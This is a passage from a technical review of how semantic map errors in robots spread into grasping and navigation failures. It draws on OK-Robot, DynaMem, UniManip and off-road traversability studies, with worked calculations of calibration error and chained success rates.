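Newer general-purpose models are much better at language, and a robot can use one to split such a request into steps, but they are less dependable at seeing. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model got all repeated tries and close variants right, the average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than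 with text. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they are not a sample of what a robot sees in a kitchen. But a household robot looks at the same shelf hundreds of times from slightly different angles, so the score for repeated tries and variants is more informative for that job than the single-try score. A map test should therefore repeat each search from several viewpoints and report how often every answer was right.

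### Testing whether the map's confidence means anything

Errors do less harm if the map signals which entries are doubtful. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the map is right. Among objects labelled with 90 per cent confidence, nine in ten labels should be correct. To measure it, testers sort the entries into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

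$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ entries. A value of 0 means perfect agreement on average.

A 3D map's calibration error depends heavily on whether it is computed over points or objects. Suppose a map contains a table made of 9,000 points and ten small objects of 100 points each, all labelled with 95 per cent confidence. The labels are right for the table and five of the small objects. Of the 10,000 points, 9,500 are labelled correctly, which matches the 95 per cent confidence, so the calibration error is 0. Of the eleven objects, only six are labelled correctly, or 55 per cent, so the error is 40 percentage points. The per-object error is the relevant one for a robot that picks things up. It also helps to report categories separately, since good calibration on chairs can hide poor calibration on knives.

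Testers should measure errors in the final map as well as in the predictions from each image, because combining views can create false confidence. Suppose ten views each give 60 per cent to "mug" and 40 per cent to "bowl". A common method multiplies the odds as if each view were independent evidence. The odds of "mug" become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98 per cent. If all ten views came from the same side in the same light, they probably share the same mistake, and the true probability is still close to 60 per cent. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques et al., 2023) compared ways of combining views on ScanNet and found that multiplying the odds in this way was among the worst calibrated.

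There is little comparable evidence for open-vocabulary maps. *OpenLex3D* measures names, rankings and outlines but not calibration. According to Rotondi and colleagues, mapping systems rarely model the uncertainty of their semantic estimates. Some systems produce percentages from CLIP scores, but these depend only on the gaps between the scores of the available labels, so there is no reason to expect them to match the true error rate. Even in driving, where detectors have reported confidence for years, the same score means different things in different systems. Kaul and colleagues accepted every detection with a score above 0.1 from three systems, and note that this threshold was stricter for some systems than for others.

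Calibration also can't reveal a missed object, because an object that isn't in the map has no confidence score. High confidence takes many examples to verify. If a tester checks 300 entries from the top group and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. With 30 entries and no errors, it could still be nearly 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the entries are independent. Six identical dining chairs are not, so they count as closer to one entry than six.

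## Tracing map errors into grasping

To fetch an object, a robot has to find it in the map, drive to within arm's reach, choose a grasp, close its gripper and put the object down somewhere else. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the most detailed records of where this goes wrong in real homes. It tested a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper on 171 pick-and-drop tasks in ten New York homes, using objects found there. The robot completed 58.5 per cent of the tasks. The result is nearly three years old and a poor guide to what current robots can do, but the study is still useful because it lists every task and the stage at which any failure occurred. The robot also never checked whether one step had worked before starting the next, so nothing corrected earlier errors before they affected the grasp.

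### How an error reaches the gripper

The robot's map came from a phone video of the room. A detector checked each frame for about 200 kinds of household object, and the software stored CLIP embeddings of the objects it found in cells 5 cm across. A search of the map always returned the best match, however low its score.

The wording of a request could determine where the robot went. A search for "orange soda can" failed, but "metallic golden beverage can" found the can. "Grey eye glass box" failed, but removing one space to make "grey eyeglass box" worked. Liu, Orru and colleagues show six such pairs. Their list of home tasks includes all six wordings that worked and none of the six that failed. They had GPT-4V write the requests to avoid their own bias, but the list suggests that somebody reworded at least some of them before the counted trials began. If so, a resident using the first words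 that came to mind would probably have seen a success rate below 58.5 per cent.

When the robot arrived, it took a new picture. A grasping model, AnyGrasp, proposed grasps for everything in view, a second model drew a mask around the requested object, and the robot discarded the grasps outside the mask. If the mask includes part of a neighbouring bowl, the robot keeps some grasps on the bowl and picks it up if one of them has the best score. A system that aims for the middle of the mask can make a similar mistake. Suppose a mug is 8 cm wide and a 16 cm bowl stands 2 cm to its right. The middle of a mask that covers both is 13 cm from the mug's left edge, which is inside the bowl.

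A bad mask can also spoil the map for later views. *DualMap* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mask that covers both a chair and the cushion on it. The chair's entry in the map gains the cushion's points, so later masks that correctly outline the cushion are matched to the chair. To correct this, the software splits an object in two when it receives two different labels in the same frame for several frames in a row.

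Small errors also matter. In *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) randomly shifted the edges of the masks, typically by about 3 pixels. That is 6 mm for an object 1.2 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. The shifts lowered DualMap's mean IoU by about 12 per cent and that of the authors' own map, which can revise individual points, by about 6 per cent.

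Glass causes a different error, because a depth camera often measures the surface behind the glass instead of the glass itself. If a tumbler stands 15 cm in front of a tiled wall and the camera measures the wall, the grasp point is 15 cm too far away, and the gripper knocks the tumbler over while reaching for it. In the sixth home, the robot failed to grasp a "translucent grey cup" in the first round of tests and failed to find it in the second. The cup is missing from the third round.

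Even with the right object and good depth, the grasp can be wrong. AnyGrasp's scores for proposed grasps are uncalibrated. Diagonal grasps on bottles slipped, and small objects left no margin for misalignment between the camera and the arm. The gripper also had trouble lifting flat objects, such as books and chocolate bars, off a surface.

Finally, the arm can hit something on its way to a good grasp. The robot approached every object along a straight line, pausing 20, 8 and 4 cm short of the grasp point, without planning a path around obstacles, and it sometimes struck a small one. Path planning helps only with obstacles that the map contains, and a single image doesn't show what is hidden behind other objects.

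### Multiplying the stages

The chance of completing the task is a product of conditional success rates:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{find})\times P(\text{grasp}\mid\text{find})\times P(\text{place}\mid\text{find, grasp})$$

The middle term is the grasp success rate among tasks in which the robot had already found the object. *UniManip* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for tasks with any number of steps.

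Before using published failure rates in this formula, one has to check what they are shares of. Liu, Orru and colleagues report that, before any tidying, 15 per cent of tasks failed in navigation, which here mostly means finding the object in the map, and 25 per cent in manipulation. Their task list contains 26 navigation failures, 42 grasping failures and 2 placing failures. The 42 are 25 per cent of all 171 tasks, but 29 per cent of the 145 tasks that reached the grasp. The correct product is therefore

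$$\frac{145}{171}\times\frac{103}{145}\times\frac{101}{103}=0.848\times 0.710\times 0.981\approx 0.59$$

The list has 101 successes, one more than a 58.5 per cent success rate implies. Treating the 25 per cent as a conditional rate would give 63 per cent.

The researchers then tidied each home twice and repeated the tests.

| | Before tidying | After first tidying | After second tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
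| Navigation failures, % of all tasks | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Grasping failures, % of all tasks | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| Successful grasps, % of tasks that reached the grasp | 71 | 82 | 86 |

Overall success reached 82.4 per cent in the tidiest round. For that round, the researchers had cleared clutter, moved objects to places the arm could reach and removed those with ambiguous names, leaving about half as many tasks as in the first round. A household that only cleared its worktops and kept all its belongings should expect a success rate below 82 per cent.

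Over all three rounds, the most common cause of failure was the search returning the wrong object (9.3 per cent of tasks), followed by grasp poses that the robot could not carry out well (8.0 per cent) and hardware problems such as the arm's 1 kg limit (7.5 per cent). A rough estimate from the conditional rates is that a perfect search, with nothing else changed, would raise the success rate before tidying from 59 to 70 per cent, while perfect grasping instead would raise it to 83 per cent.

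The first estimate is probably too generous. It assumes that the 26 objects the robot couldn't find would have been as easy to grasp as the others, but stages that share a map tend to fail on the same objects. A bad mask changes an object's embedding, which the search uses, and its outline, which the grasp uses. It also changes the outline of the neighbouring object that the arm has to avoid. A missing depth reading can remove a glass from the search, the grasp and obstacle avoidance. OK-Robot reduces this dependence by taking a new picture on arrival, so the grasp does not reuse the old mask. However, both stages still use the same text query and measure depth in ways that fail on glass.

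Dependence between stages can make overall success higher than the product of the separately measured rates. This happens when the same few objects are hard at every stage, because the failures then fall on the same tasks. Dependence is dangerous when a system relies on one stage to catch another's mistakes, since both stages tend to fail on the same objects.

Suppose one object in ten is glass. For ordinary objects, the search is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a check on arrival misses 10 per cent of those mistakes. For glass, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. Averaged over all objects, the search is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time and the check's miss rate is 17 per cent. Multiplying these suggests that the robot will pick up the wrong object unnoticed in 1.6 per cent of tasks. The true figure is

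$$0.9\times 0.05\times 0.10+0.1\times 0.50\times 0.80=0.0445$$

or 4.5 per cent, nearly three times as high. A check with a different sensor, such as one that weighs the object in the gripper, would be less likely to fail on the same objects.

### A 2026 system with fewer semantic errors

UniManip mostly controls an arm at a table, using one camera on its wrist. A vision-language model builds a small scene graph of the objects that matter for the task. After each step the software compares the outcome with what it expected, and repairs the plan if they differ. On the hardest tasks, 40 per cent of trials went wrong before any repair:

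| What went wrong | Share of all trials, % |
|---|---|
| Failed grasp | 16 |
| Error in the arm's or base's motion | 10 |
| Gripper hit a neighbouring object | 5 |
| Wrong understanding of the object or place | 5 |
| Bad placement | 4 |

UniManip's 5 per cent for semantic errors can't be compared directly with OK-Robot's 15 per cent for navigation, so the lower figure doesn't show that robots have become better at finding things. OK-Robot searched a scan of the room for whatever objects the household owned, while UniManip usually chose among a handful of fruits, bowls and plates within view of its camera. The robots, the tasks and the categories of failure also differed.

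In both studies, grasping failed more often than finding the object, and depth was partly to blame. Liu, Xue and colleagues attribute most of their failed grasps to depth estimated from a single view, especially of transparent or shiny things such as plastic bottles. Some of what both studies count as grasping failures are therefore errors in the geometry the robot was working from. The figures "5 per cent semantic, 16 per cent grasping" don't prove that the robot's model of the scene is fine and only the gripper needs work.

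In a separate set of 90 trials, success was 51 per cent without recovery and 80 per cent with up to three recovery attempts, so recovery prevented about 59 per cent of the failures. It made the average task 14 per cent longer. But recovery cannot correct an error that persists. If the camera measures the wall behind the tumbler again, the robot's second attempt goes to the same wrong place.

### When objects have moved

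OK-Robot made its map once and never updated it, so it could not cope when people moved objects. In *DynaMem*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by rearranging objects in three rooms, three times each, while the robot worked through 30 tasks. OK-Robot completed 30 per cent of its tasks and failed 53 per cent because the object had moved. DynaMem, which uses much the same grasping software with a map that updates, completed 70 per cent and failed 7 per cent because the object had moved.

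DynaMem deletes a cell when the camera measures a surface behind it, such as the wall behind a box that has since been removed. It applies this rule only within 2 m, because depth readings are too noisy farther away. To search for an object, DynaMem finds the best match, retrieves the latest picture of that spot and uses a detector to check whether the object is there. If the detector finds nothing, the robot reports that it hasn't found the object, and can explore further.

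The detector's confirmation improved DynaMem's accuracy more than deletion did. On recorded searches in nine changing environments, DynaMem answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 67.8 per cent without deletion and 59.2 per cent without confirmation. Five people who answered the same questions averaged 81.9 per cent, so some questions were hard for people too. In two real apartments, a version that combined two search methods completed 9 of 17 tasks. Four of the eight failures were in navigation, three in grasping and one in placing.

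DualMap relies on the fact that furniture rarely moves. Its long-term map keeps the furniture and records which small objects were on each piece. If the robot doesn't find a mug on the desk, it notes what it saw on the way and tries the next most likely place. In simulation, the robot found 70.5 per cent of objects that had stayed put, 64.8 per cent of those that had moved on the same piece of furniture, and 60.3 per cent of those that had moved to another piece. On a real wheeled robot in an apartment, the success rate fell from 69.6 to 51.5 per cent when objects had moved.

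In Jiang and colleagues' tests with objects on new furniture, false matches, in which the robot accepted the wrong object, caused 15 of the 21 failures, or about 71 per cent. The robot only occasionally failed because it ran out of attempts. Jiang and colleagues report that false matches made up 28.3 per cent of failures, but their three causes of failure add up to 39.6 per cent, which is the overall failure rate, so these must be shares of all trials. The tests also counted a search as successful if the robot stopped within a metre of the object, which is far too coarse for a gripper.

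Fu and colleagues give each point in the map a score, which rises when a new view supports the point and falls when a view contradicts it. They delete points whose scores fall too low. A detection with confidence $c$ adds $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ to the points inside its mask, which is 0.85 for a confidence of 70 per cent. A point loses 0.85 when the camera looks straight through it, so one such view cancels one detection at 70 per cent confidence. A point that is visible but outside the object's new mask loses only 0.2. If a bad mask adds a cushion's points to a chair once, at 70 per cent confidence, it takes five views with correct masks to outweigh the mistake.

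In a test with 26 moved objects, this method removed all 26 old entries and found 24 objects in their new places. DualMap removed 10 and found 15. The removal counts overstate the difference in updating, because DualMap had mapped only 12 of the objects in their original places and removed 10 of those. Its larger problem was failing to map the other 14.

Deleting old entries can also remove objects that are still there. If a camera looks through a glass tumbler and measures the wall behind it, both DynaMem's rule and Fu's would tend to erase the tumbler from the map. Fu's formula also lowers the score when a detection has less than 50 per cent confidence, so an unusual object that the detector barely recognises could gradually disappear from the map while the robot looks at it, unless the software filters out such detections first. DualMap removes an object if no single label accounts for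 at least two thirds of its views. These rules produce cleaner maps and better scores, but a wrong deletion sends the robot on a wasted trip if it uses the map only for searching, and can cause a collision if the arm also uses the map to avoid obstacles.

### When the user gives the wrong location

Wrong information can also come from the person asking. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-vocabulary Mobile Manipulation in Unseen Dynamic Environments with 3D Semantic Maps*, tested this with a robot that searched a space of over 200 m², divided into five areas such as a washing area and an entertainment area. A language model ranked the areas by how likely each was to contain the object, and an area named by the user went to the top of the list. The experiment had 135 episodes:

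| Group | Episodes | Object in the first area searched | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 45 | 33 | 33 |
| Areas searched in random order | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Correct hint | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Object in an unlikely area | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Misleading hint | 15 | 0 | 10 |

When someone asked for a controller "from the washing area", the robot went there, found nothing, then tried the entertainment area and brought the controller back. Misleading hints made the searches longer, but the robot still completed two thirds of the tasks. With only 15 episodes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether misleading hints lowered it. The same uncertainty applies to the surprising result that the robot completed fewer tasks when given correct hints than when objects were in unlikely places.

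The map itself was not wrong in these tests. The robot could recover from a wrong hint about the area because it looked for the object on arrival and had a second model approve each detection before it reached out, so the hint only delayed it. A wrong label on the object in front of the gripper would be a more serious test, because the second model would have to catch it. Qiu and colleagues didn't deliberately introduce such errors.

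### Robots without an explicit map

One response to these map errors is to do without the map. A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. It stores no labels that could go out of date and passes no masks between stages.

A vision-language-action model can still pick up the wrong object. Liu, Xue and colleagues trained three of these models, π0, NORA and NORA-1.5, on 1,000 demonstrations with their own robot arm, then tested them on tasks that included unfamiliar objects. Nine of the tasks had a distractor object nearby. In 90 trials per system on those tasks, π0 grasped the wrong object 49 times and the two NORA models 14 times each, compared with 7 for UniManip. When told to put an orange on a green plate with a banana nearby, π0 reached for the banana in all ten trials. All four systems succeeded in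 all ten trials of a task with familiar objects, putting a carrot on a yellow plate.

UniManip's developers ran the comparison themselves, with only ten trials per task, and newer models may do better than π0, which dates from 2024. Still, it shows that systems without maps also confuse objects. When a map-based robot picks up the wrong thing, an engineer can look up the label, mask and score that led to the error. A vision-language-action model normally leaves no such record, so the engineer sees only that the arm went to the wrong object.

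There is also some evidence that an explicit record helps. When the same researchers removed UniManip's graph but kept its detector, motion planner and recovery routine, success in cluttered scenes fell from 83 to 40 per cent over 80 trials. The effect varied by task. Without the graph, the robot never got the tomato into the basket, but it put the cucumber on its plate eight times out of ten.

### Failed tasks and physical harm

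None of these success rates measures how often a robot breaks something or hurts someone. A gripper that closes on air counts as a failure even though it does no damage, and a robot that knocks over a glass while reaching for a mug still counts as a success if it delivers the mug.

UniManip reports both task success and collisions, which is rare. Adding a planner that keeps the arm away from obstacles barely changed task success, which went from 52 to 51 per cent, but collisions with the edges of objects such as bowls fell from 38.9 to 5.6 per cent, which would be 35 and 5 of the 90 trials. Task success alone would not have shown the planner's benefit. The planner allows 5 cm of clearance and treats the space below any visible surface as solid, because the camera can't see what is under the rim of a basket. These measures don't protect against hitting a glass that the depth camera missed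 altogether.

OK-Robot can complete a placement task while handling the object unsafely. To avoid hitting the target surface, the robot opens its gripper 20 cm above the highest nearby point. This is safe for a towel, but a drinking glass that fell the full 20 cm would hit the table at about 2 m/s, and the task would still count as complete if the glass stayed on the table. When DynaMem plans where to drive, it treats anything lower than 20 cm as floor, including shoes, pet bowls and sleeping cats.

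Task success rates, like most map scores, also count every mix-up equally, so picking up the wrong medicine counts the same as picking up the wrong toy. The home tasks in *OK-Robot* included cough syrup, two inhalers in one home and several unnamed medicines, as well as shampoo and a toy dragon.

A tester can record the missing information with little extra work by logging every contact with something other than the target, everything the robot drops or spills, and every wrong object it hands over, along with the type of object. The log should also include recovery attempts, since each one is another chance to knock something over. Testers could then use it to check whether a filter on the arm's motion reduces harmful contact when task success stays the same. Measuring rare accidents would take many more trials than these studies ran. Even if OK-Robot had broken nothing in 171 tasks, its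 true breakage rate could still have been almost 2 per cent, or roughly one broken object a week for a robot that fetches eight things a day.

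## Tracing map errors into navigation, indoors and off road

A semantic map can send a robot to the wrong place, or it can misrepresent how passable the ground is along the way, so that the robot avoids grass it could cross or drives into a stream. Wrong destinations are the main failure recorded indoors, because building floors are mostly flat and a planner can treat nearly everything that sticks up as an obstacle. Outdoors, errors about the ground matter at least as much.

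### Searching a building for an object

The usual indoor test is object-goal navigation. A simulated robot starts in a scanned building it has never seen, receives the name of an object such as "sofa", and has 500 steps to find one and issue a stop command. Each step moves it 25 cm or turns it 30 degrees. The robot builds its map as it goes, so these tests don't measure the effect of outdated maps, which caused problems in the grasping studies.

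Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BeliefMapNav*, divide the building into 25 cm cells and score each one for how likely it is to contain the target. A language model suggests rooms, areas and objects that the target is usually near, with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each. The score of cell $u$ is

$$b_u = s_u(\text{target})+\sum_i \alpha_i\, s_u(i)$$

where $s_u$ is the CLIP similarity between a phrase and what the camera saw there. The software lowers the scores of cells that the camera has already inspected. It then decides in which order to visit the frontiers, the edges between explored and unexplored space, so that the expected distance to the target is as short as possible.

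The robot found its target in 61.4 per cent of searches in HM3D. Detector errors, including both false positives and misses, caused 48.32 per cent of the failures (about 19 per cent of all searches). In another 36.78 per cent of failures (about 14 per cent of searches), the target was on a different floor and the robot failed to recognise the stairs or to get up or down them. In 12.82 per cent of failures (about 5 per cent of searches), the target was on the same floor but the robot never found it.

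Failures on stairs have little to do with semantic mapping and do not matter for a robot in a single-storey flat. Detector errors make up 76 per cent of the other failures.

*OpenFrontier* (Padilla-Cerdio, Sun and colleagues, 2026) navigates without a dense semantic map. It marks the frontiers on the camera image and uses a vision-language model to estimate how likely each one is to lead to the target. The robot succeeded in 77.3 per cent of searches in HM3D, but in about 40 per cent on two benchmarks with more varied targets. On all three, the two most common failures were false positives and running out of steps.

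Detection also appears to be a common source of failure in other studies. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), 120 of 1,000 searches failed, 68 of them because the detector mislabelled something, most often a bed as a sofa. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), the robot's detections missed the real target's position in 115 of 600 searches. Of those, 72 ended with a stop in the wrong place, and only 30 had no detections at all.

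The share of searches with false positives varies with image quality. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports false positives in 8.8 per cent of searches in HM3D and 19.7 per cent in MP3D, another collection of scanned buildings. Zhou and colleagues describe the MP3D scans as poorer, which makes objects harder to recognise. Neither figure transfers directly to a home, where a robot's camera avoids the flaws of a 3D scan but has to cope with motion blur and dim hallways.

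Some of these false positives are correct stops. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes a robot that stopped in front of an unannotated television and failed the test because the nearest annotated one was 11.3 m away. Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues found similar cases. None of these breakdowns reports how many there were, so the true rate of wrong stops is lower than the reported one by an unknown amount. A tester can identify these correct stops by looking at the last picture from each failed search.

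### Why a false positive ends a search and a miss prolongs it

In *OpenFrontier*, the detector SAM3 searches the camera images for the target. When it finds a match, the software estimates the object's position and adds a viewpoint in front of it with effectively infinite priority, so the robot stops exploring and goes there. From that viewpoint, a vision-language model estimates the probability that the target is present, within five metres and reachable. Under the model's prompt, reflections in mirrors and objects behind glass count as absent. If the probability is above 0.7, the robot drives up to the object and stops. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and continues searching.

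A false positive that passes this check ends the search, even if the right object is in the next room. After a miss, the robot keeps exploring until it runs out of steps, and it may see the object again from another side.

A longer search gives a robot more chances to find a target it missed, but also more chances to accept the wrong object. Suppose a robot passes twelve objects that somewhat resemble the target before reaching it, and has a 2 per cent chance of accepting each by mistake. The chance of getting past all twelve is $0.98^{12}$, or 78 per cent, so more than a fifth of searches end at the wrong object. If the detector also misses the real target in 20 per cent of views, three independent views reduce the chance of missing it to 0.8 per cent. A detector threshold that works in a studio flat may therefore be too loose for a warehouse, where the robot passes more objects.

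Views are rarely independent, and some software makes a missed detection harder to correct. *BeliefMapNav* multiplies each cell's score by a factor that falls when the cell is in view but the target isn't detected. At a suitable distance, the factor drops to 0 for a cell in the centre of the image and to 0.5 for one halfway to the side edge, and it never rises again. If the detector misses a sofa in plain view, the sofa's cell scores 0 and its score can't prompt a return visit, although the robot can still detect the sofa in passing.

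The rule helps on average. Without it, success fell from 62.5 to 57.2 per cent over 400 searches, because the robot went back to places it had already seen. But the range of distances at which the software relies on the detector is a language model's estimate. It would be safer to set the range from measured miss rates, such as how often the detector misses a sofa at three metres, and these aren't difficult to collect.

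*CLOSER* (2026) adds a more careful check before the robot stops, and tests it on VLFM, an older system that also ranks frontiers with a vision-language model. On its own, VLFM stopped at the wrong object in 19.4 per cent of searches and rejected the right one in 13.8 per cent. Together these errors made up more than 90 per cent of its failures. The extra check reduced wrong stops to 6.4 per cent and wrong rejections to 9.3 per cent.

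Success rose only from 63.6 to 66.1 per cent. Exploration and other failures rose from 3.2 to 18.2 per cent, as many of the searches that no longer ended early ran out of time, collided with something or finished with a candidate still unchecked. This is still a good trade-off for a robot fetching medicine, since returning with nothing is much better than bringing the wrong bottle. But some of the longer searches ended in collisions, so the robot isn't necessarily safer.

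Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Padilla-Cerdio and colleagues also sent a Spot robot to look for objects such as a fire extinguisher and a microwave in a large building, and it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

### Turning labels into driving costs

Given a destination, the planner searches its costmap for the lowest-cost path. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) describes three sources for the costs. Software can calculate them from the shape of the ground, such as its slope and step height. It can also recognise the terrain type and look up its cost. Or it can learn them from the vibration and wheel slip that a vehicle recorded on similar ground.

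Jia and colleagues find an initial path with A*, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a grid. Moving from cell $i$ to a neighbouring cell $j$ costs the average of the two cells' costs, multiplied by the distance between their centres:

$$\text{cost}(i\to j)=\frac{c_i+c_j}{2}\,d_{ij}$$

Suppose a robot has to cross five cells in a row, each 1 m wide. Four are gravel, with a cost of 1, and the middle one has a cost of $c$. The direct route then costs $1+\frac{1+c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}+1=3+c$. A detour over a footbridge is 10 m of gravel and costs 10. With invented costs of 3 for grass and 20 for water or rock, a mistake about the middle cell has these effects:

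| Middle cell | What the map records | Direct route costs | Robot's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | Water | 23 | Bridge | Correct |
| Stream | Gravel | 4 | Direct | Drives into the stream |
| Tall grass | Grass | 6 | Direct | Correct |
| Tall grass | Rock | 23 | Bridge | Drives 6 m further than necessary |

The robot takes the bridge only if driving straight ahead costs more than 7. When the software is unsure what a cell contains, it averages the costs. If it gives the cell a 70 per cent chance of being gravel and a 30 per cent chance of being water, the average is $0.7\times 1+0.3\times 20=6.7$, and the robot drives straight ahead into what may be a stream. To make it take the bridge, water would have to cost more than 21 when the chance of water is 30 per cent, and more than 121 when the chance is 5 per cent. Whoever fills in the cost table is therefore also deciding,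 perhaps without realising it, how sure the robot must be before it takes a risk.

A wrong cost can also change the robot's speed. Jia and colleagues calculate a preferred speed from the predicted bumpiness $b$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{w_{\text{time}}}{w_{\text{bump}}\,b^{\alpha}}}$$

The two weights set the balance between saving time and avoiding jolts, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the robot vary its speed more. If $\alpha$ is 3 and the map underestimates the bumpiness of a patch of rocks by half, the robot's preferred speed over the rocks is 2.8 times what it should be, unless another speed limit applies first.

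### Where labels and geometry disagree

A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, registers tall grass as a solid mass about as high as a boulder. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) reports that the software couldn't tell high grass from trees or rocks and took poor routes as a result. A semantic label could correct the error, since grass and rock look quite different in camera images.

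Still water causes the opposite error. Its surface is level and smooth, so a planner that uses only geometry may treat a pond or a flooded road as the best ground in the area. A semantic label can again help, if the classifier recognises water despite reflections of the sky and trees.

Fallen leaves are instead a problem for the camera, because they cover rocks, roots and the edge of a path with the same brown surface. The label "leaves" is correct but doesn't show what is underneath. A lidar may still detect a bump if the rock is large enough.

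A hole or ditch can be hard for either kind of sensor to detect because most of its inside is hidden from view. Suppose a lidar 1 m above the ground is 5 m from a ditch half a metre wide. A beam that just clears the near edge drops only 10 cm before it reaches the far wall, so the lidar can't detect anything below that. The opening spans about one degree from the sensor, so beams 1.4 degrees apart may all miss it, and the map then shows a small gap in the data like thousands of others.

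Tuning the geometric software doesn't fully solve these problems. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) adapted open-source driving software to building sites, where one group of settings marked uneven ground as obstacles and another marked rocks as ground. According to the paper, the software must also detect holes, trenches and drop-offs, because a surface identified as ground may not be safe to drive on.

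Even a correct label may be assigned the wrong traversal cost. *STONE Dataset* (2026) shows a scene in which the label "vegetation" covers both low plants that a robot can drive over and a roadside bush that it can't, so a cost table with one entry for vegetation will be wrong for one of them.

The right cost also depends on the vehicle and its speed. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), an off-road vehicle accelerated and jumped a ditch, while the same model with settings for a slow vehicle went round it. Jumping a snow-filled ditch took 40.1 per cent of the time that a planner needed to avoid it. A map that stores one cost per cell cannot represent this difference. If two robots share such a map, the slower one could receive a route that only the faster one can drive safely.

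### Off-road tests with the robot driving

Several studies have tested how much these errors matter when the robot acts on its own map. Jia and colleagues compared three systems in a simulated grassland and forest. The first estimated how hard the ground was to cross from its shape alone. The second, WayFASTER, was trained on how well a vehicle kept up its commanded speed. The third, their own system TRAIL, combined the shape of the ground with predicted bumpiness.

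In the grassland, a rock was hidden in tall grass. The geometric system couldn't distinguish the rock from the grass, so it rated nearly all the terrain as equally traversable and drove over the rock. Its peak vertical acceleration averaged 75.8 m/s², almost eight times gravity, compared with 4.4 m/s² for TRAIL. Both systems scored 100 per cent for success because both reached the goal.

The forest had eight routes, with three runs per system on each. Leaves covered most of the rocks.

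| System | Runs that reached the goal, out of 24 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 15 | Treated grass and bushes as solid, then took long detours or found no way through |
| WayFASTER | 9 | Treated a tree and a log as passable, and missed leaf-covered rocks |
| TRAIL | 23 | One failure, after a wheel struck a tree trunk |

WayFASTER's errors are more dangerous. All three systems learned from about 27 minutes of driving in which the vehicle avoided trees, so the recordings contained no example of hitting one. This gap led to WayFASTER's errors because it rates ground only from past driving, and such systems have the least data on the obstacles they most need to avoid. TRAIL avoided this problem because it penalized trees based on their shape.

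TRAIL's developers ran this test themselves, with only three runs per route, and had to write their own version of the geometric system because no public code existed. The types of error are therefore probably more reliable than the exact scores.

*PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a real wheeled vehicle on a 1,277 m route, driven five times over three days. The vehicle first plans a path from geometry alone. If it finds none, the software sends lidar images of the blocked area to GPT-5, which predicts the vehicle's power use, vibration and wheel slip there. The planner then tries again using these predictions, and a person takes over if it still finds no path.

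GPT-5's predictions matched earlier recordings reasonably well, accounting for 74 per cent of the variation in measured power use, 67 per cent in vibration and 57 per cent in slip. The software gives more weight to the predictions that matched better.

| Part of the route | Length, m | Driven by the robot, %: geometry only | With GPT-5 | Takeovers: geometry only | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
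| Around buildings | 319 | 85.2 | 96.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grass | 221 | 12.3 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Woods | 356 | 22.7 | 92.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Car park | 381 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole route | 1,277 | 59.6 | 97.0 | 11 | 3 |

The takeover counts are evidently per run, since 59.6 per cent of 1,277 m, divided by 11, gives the 69.2 m between takeovers that Jiao and colleagues report. With geometry alone, 8 of the 11 takeovers were unnecessary because the ground ahead was passable. With GPT-5, there were only three takeovers, all necessary, at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human mannequin. The average run took 65 minutes with GPT-5 and 45 minutes with geometry alone, although a person drove 40 per cent of the route in the geometry-only runs.

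The experiment shows how much a purely geometric map hinders navigation in grass and woodland, but it gives less assurance about safety. The software consults GPT-5 only when geometry blocks the way, so labels can remove obstacles but never add them, as in the curtain experiment. If the lidar shows a pond as flat ground, the software never sends GPT-5 the image. The prompt also covers power, vibration and slip, which measure the ground's effect on the vehicle, not the harm the vehicle might do to something lying in the grass. The vehicle stopped for the mannequin in all five runs, but it was the same mannequin each time.

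Errors beyond the range of the robot's sensors also matter, because a robot can choose well for the next 20 m and still end up in a dead end. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained a model to predict how traversable terrain is from overhead data such as satellite images, using 1,130 km of GPS tracks from human drivers. On seven routes at two sites, planning with the model reduced takeovers by about 85 per cent compared with local planning alone, and its paths were within 5.5 per cent of the length of a human driver's. The robot still has to check the ground in front of it, because satellite images can miss recent changes such as a fallen branch.

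### A 3D scene graph in the field

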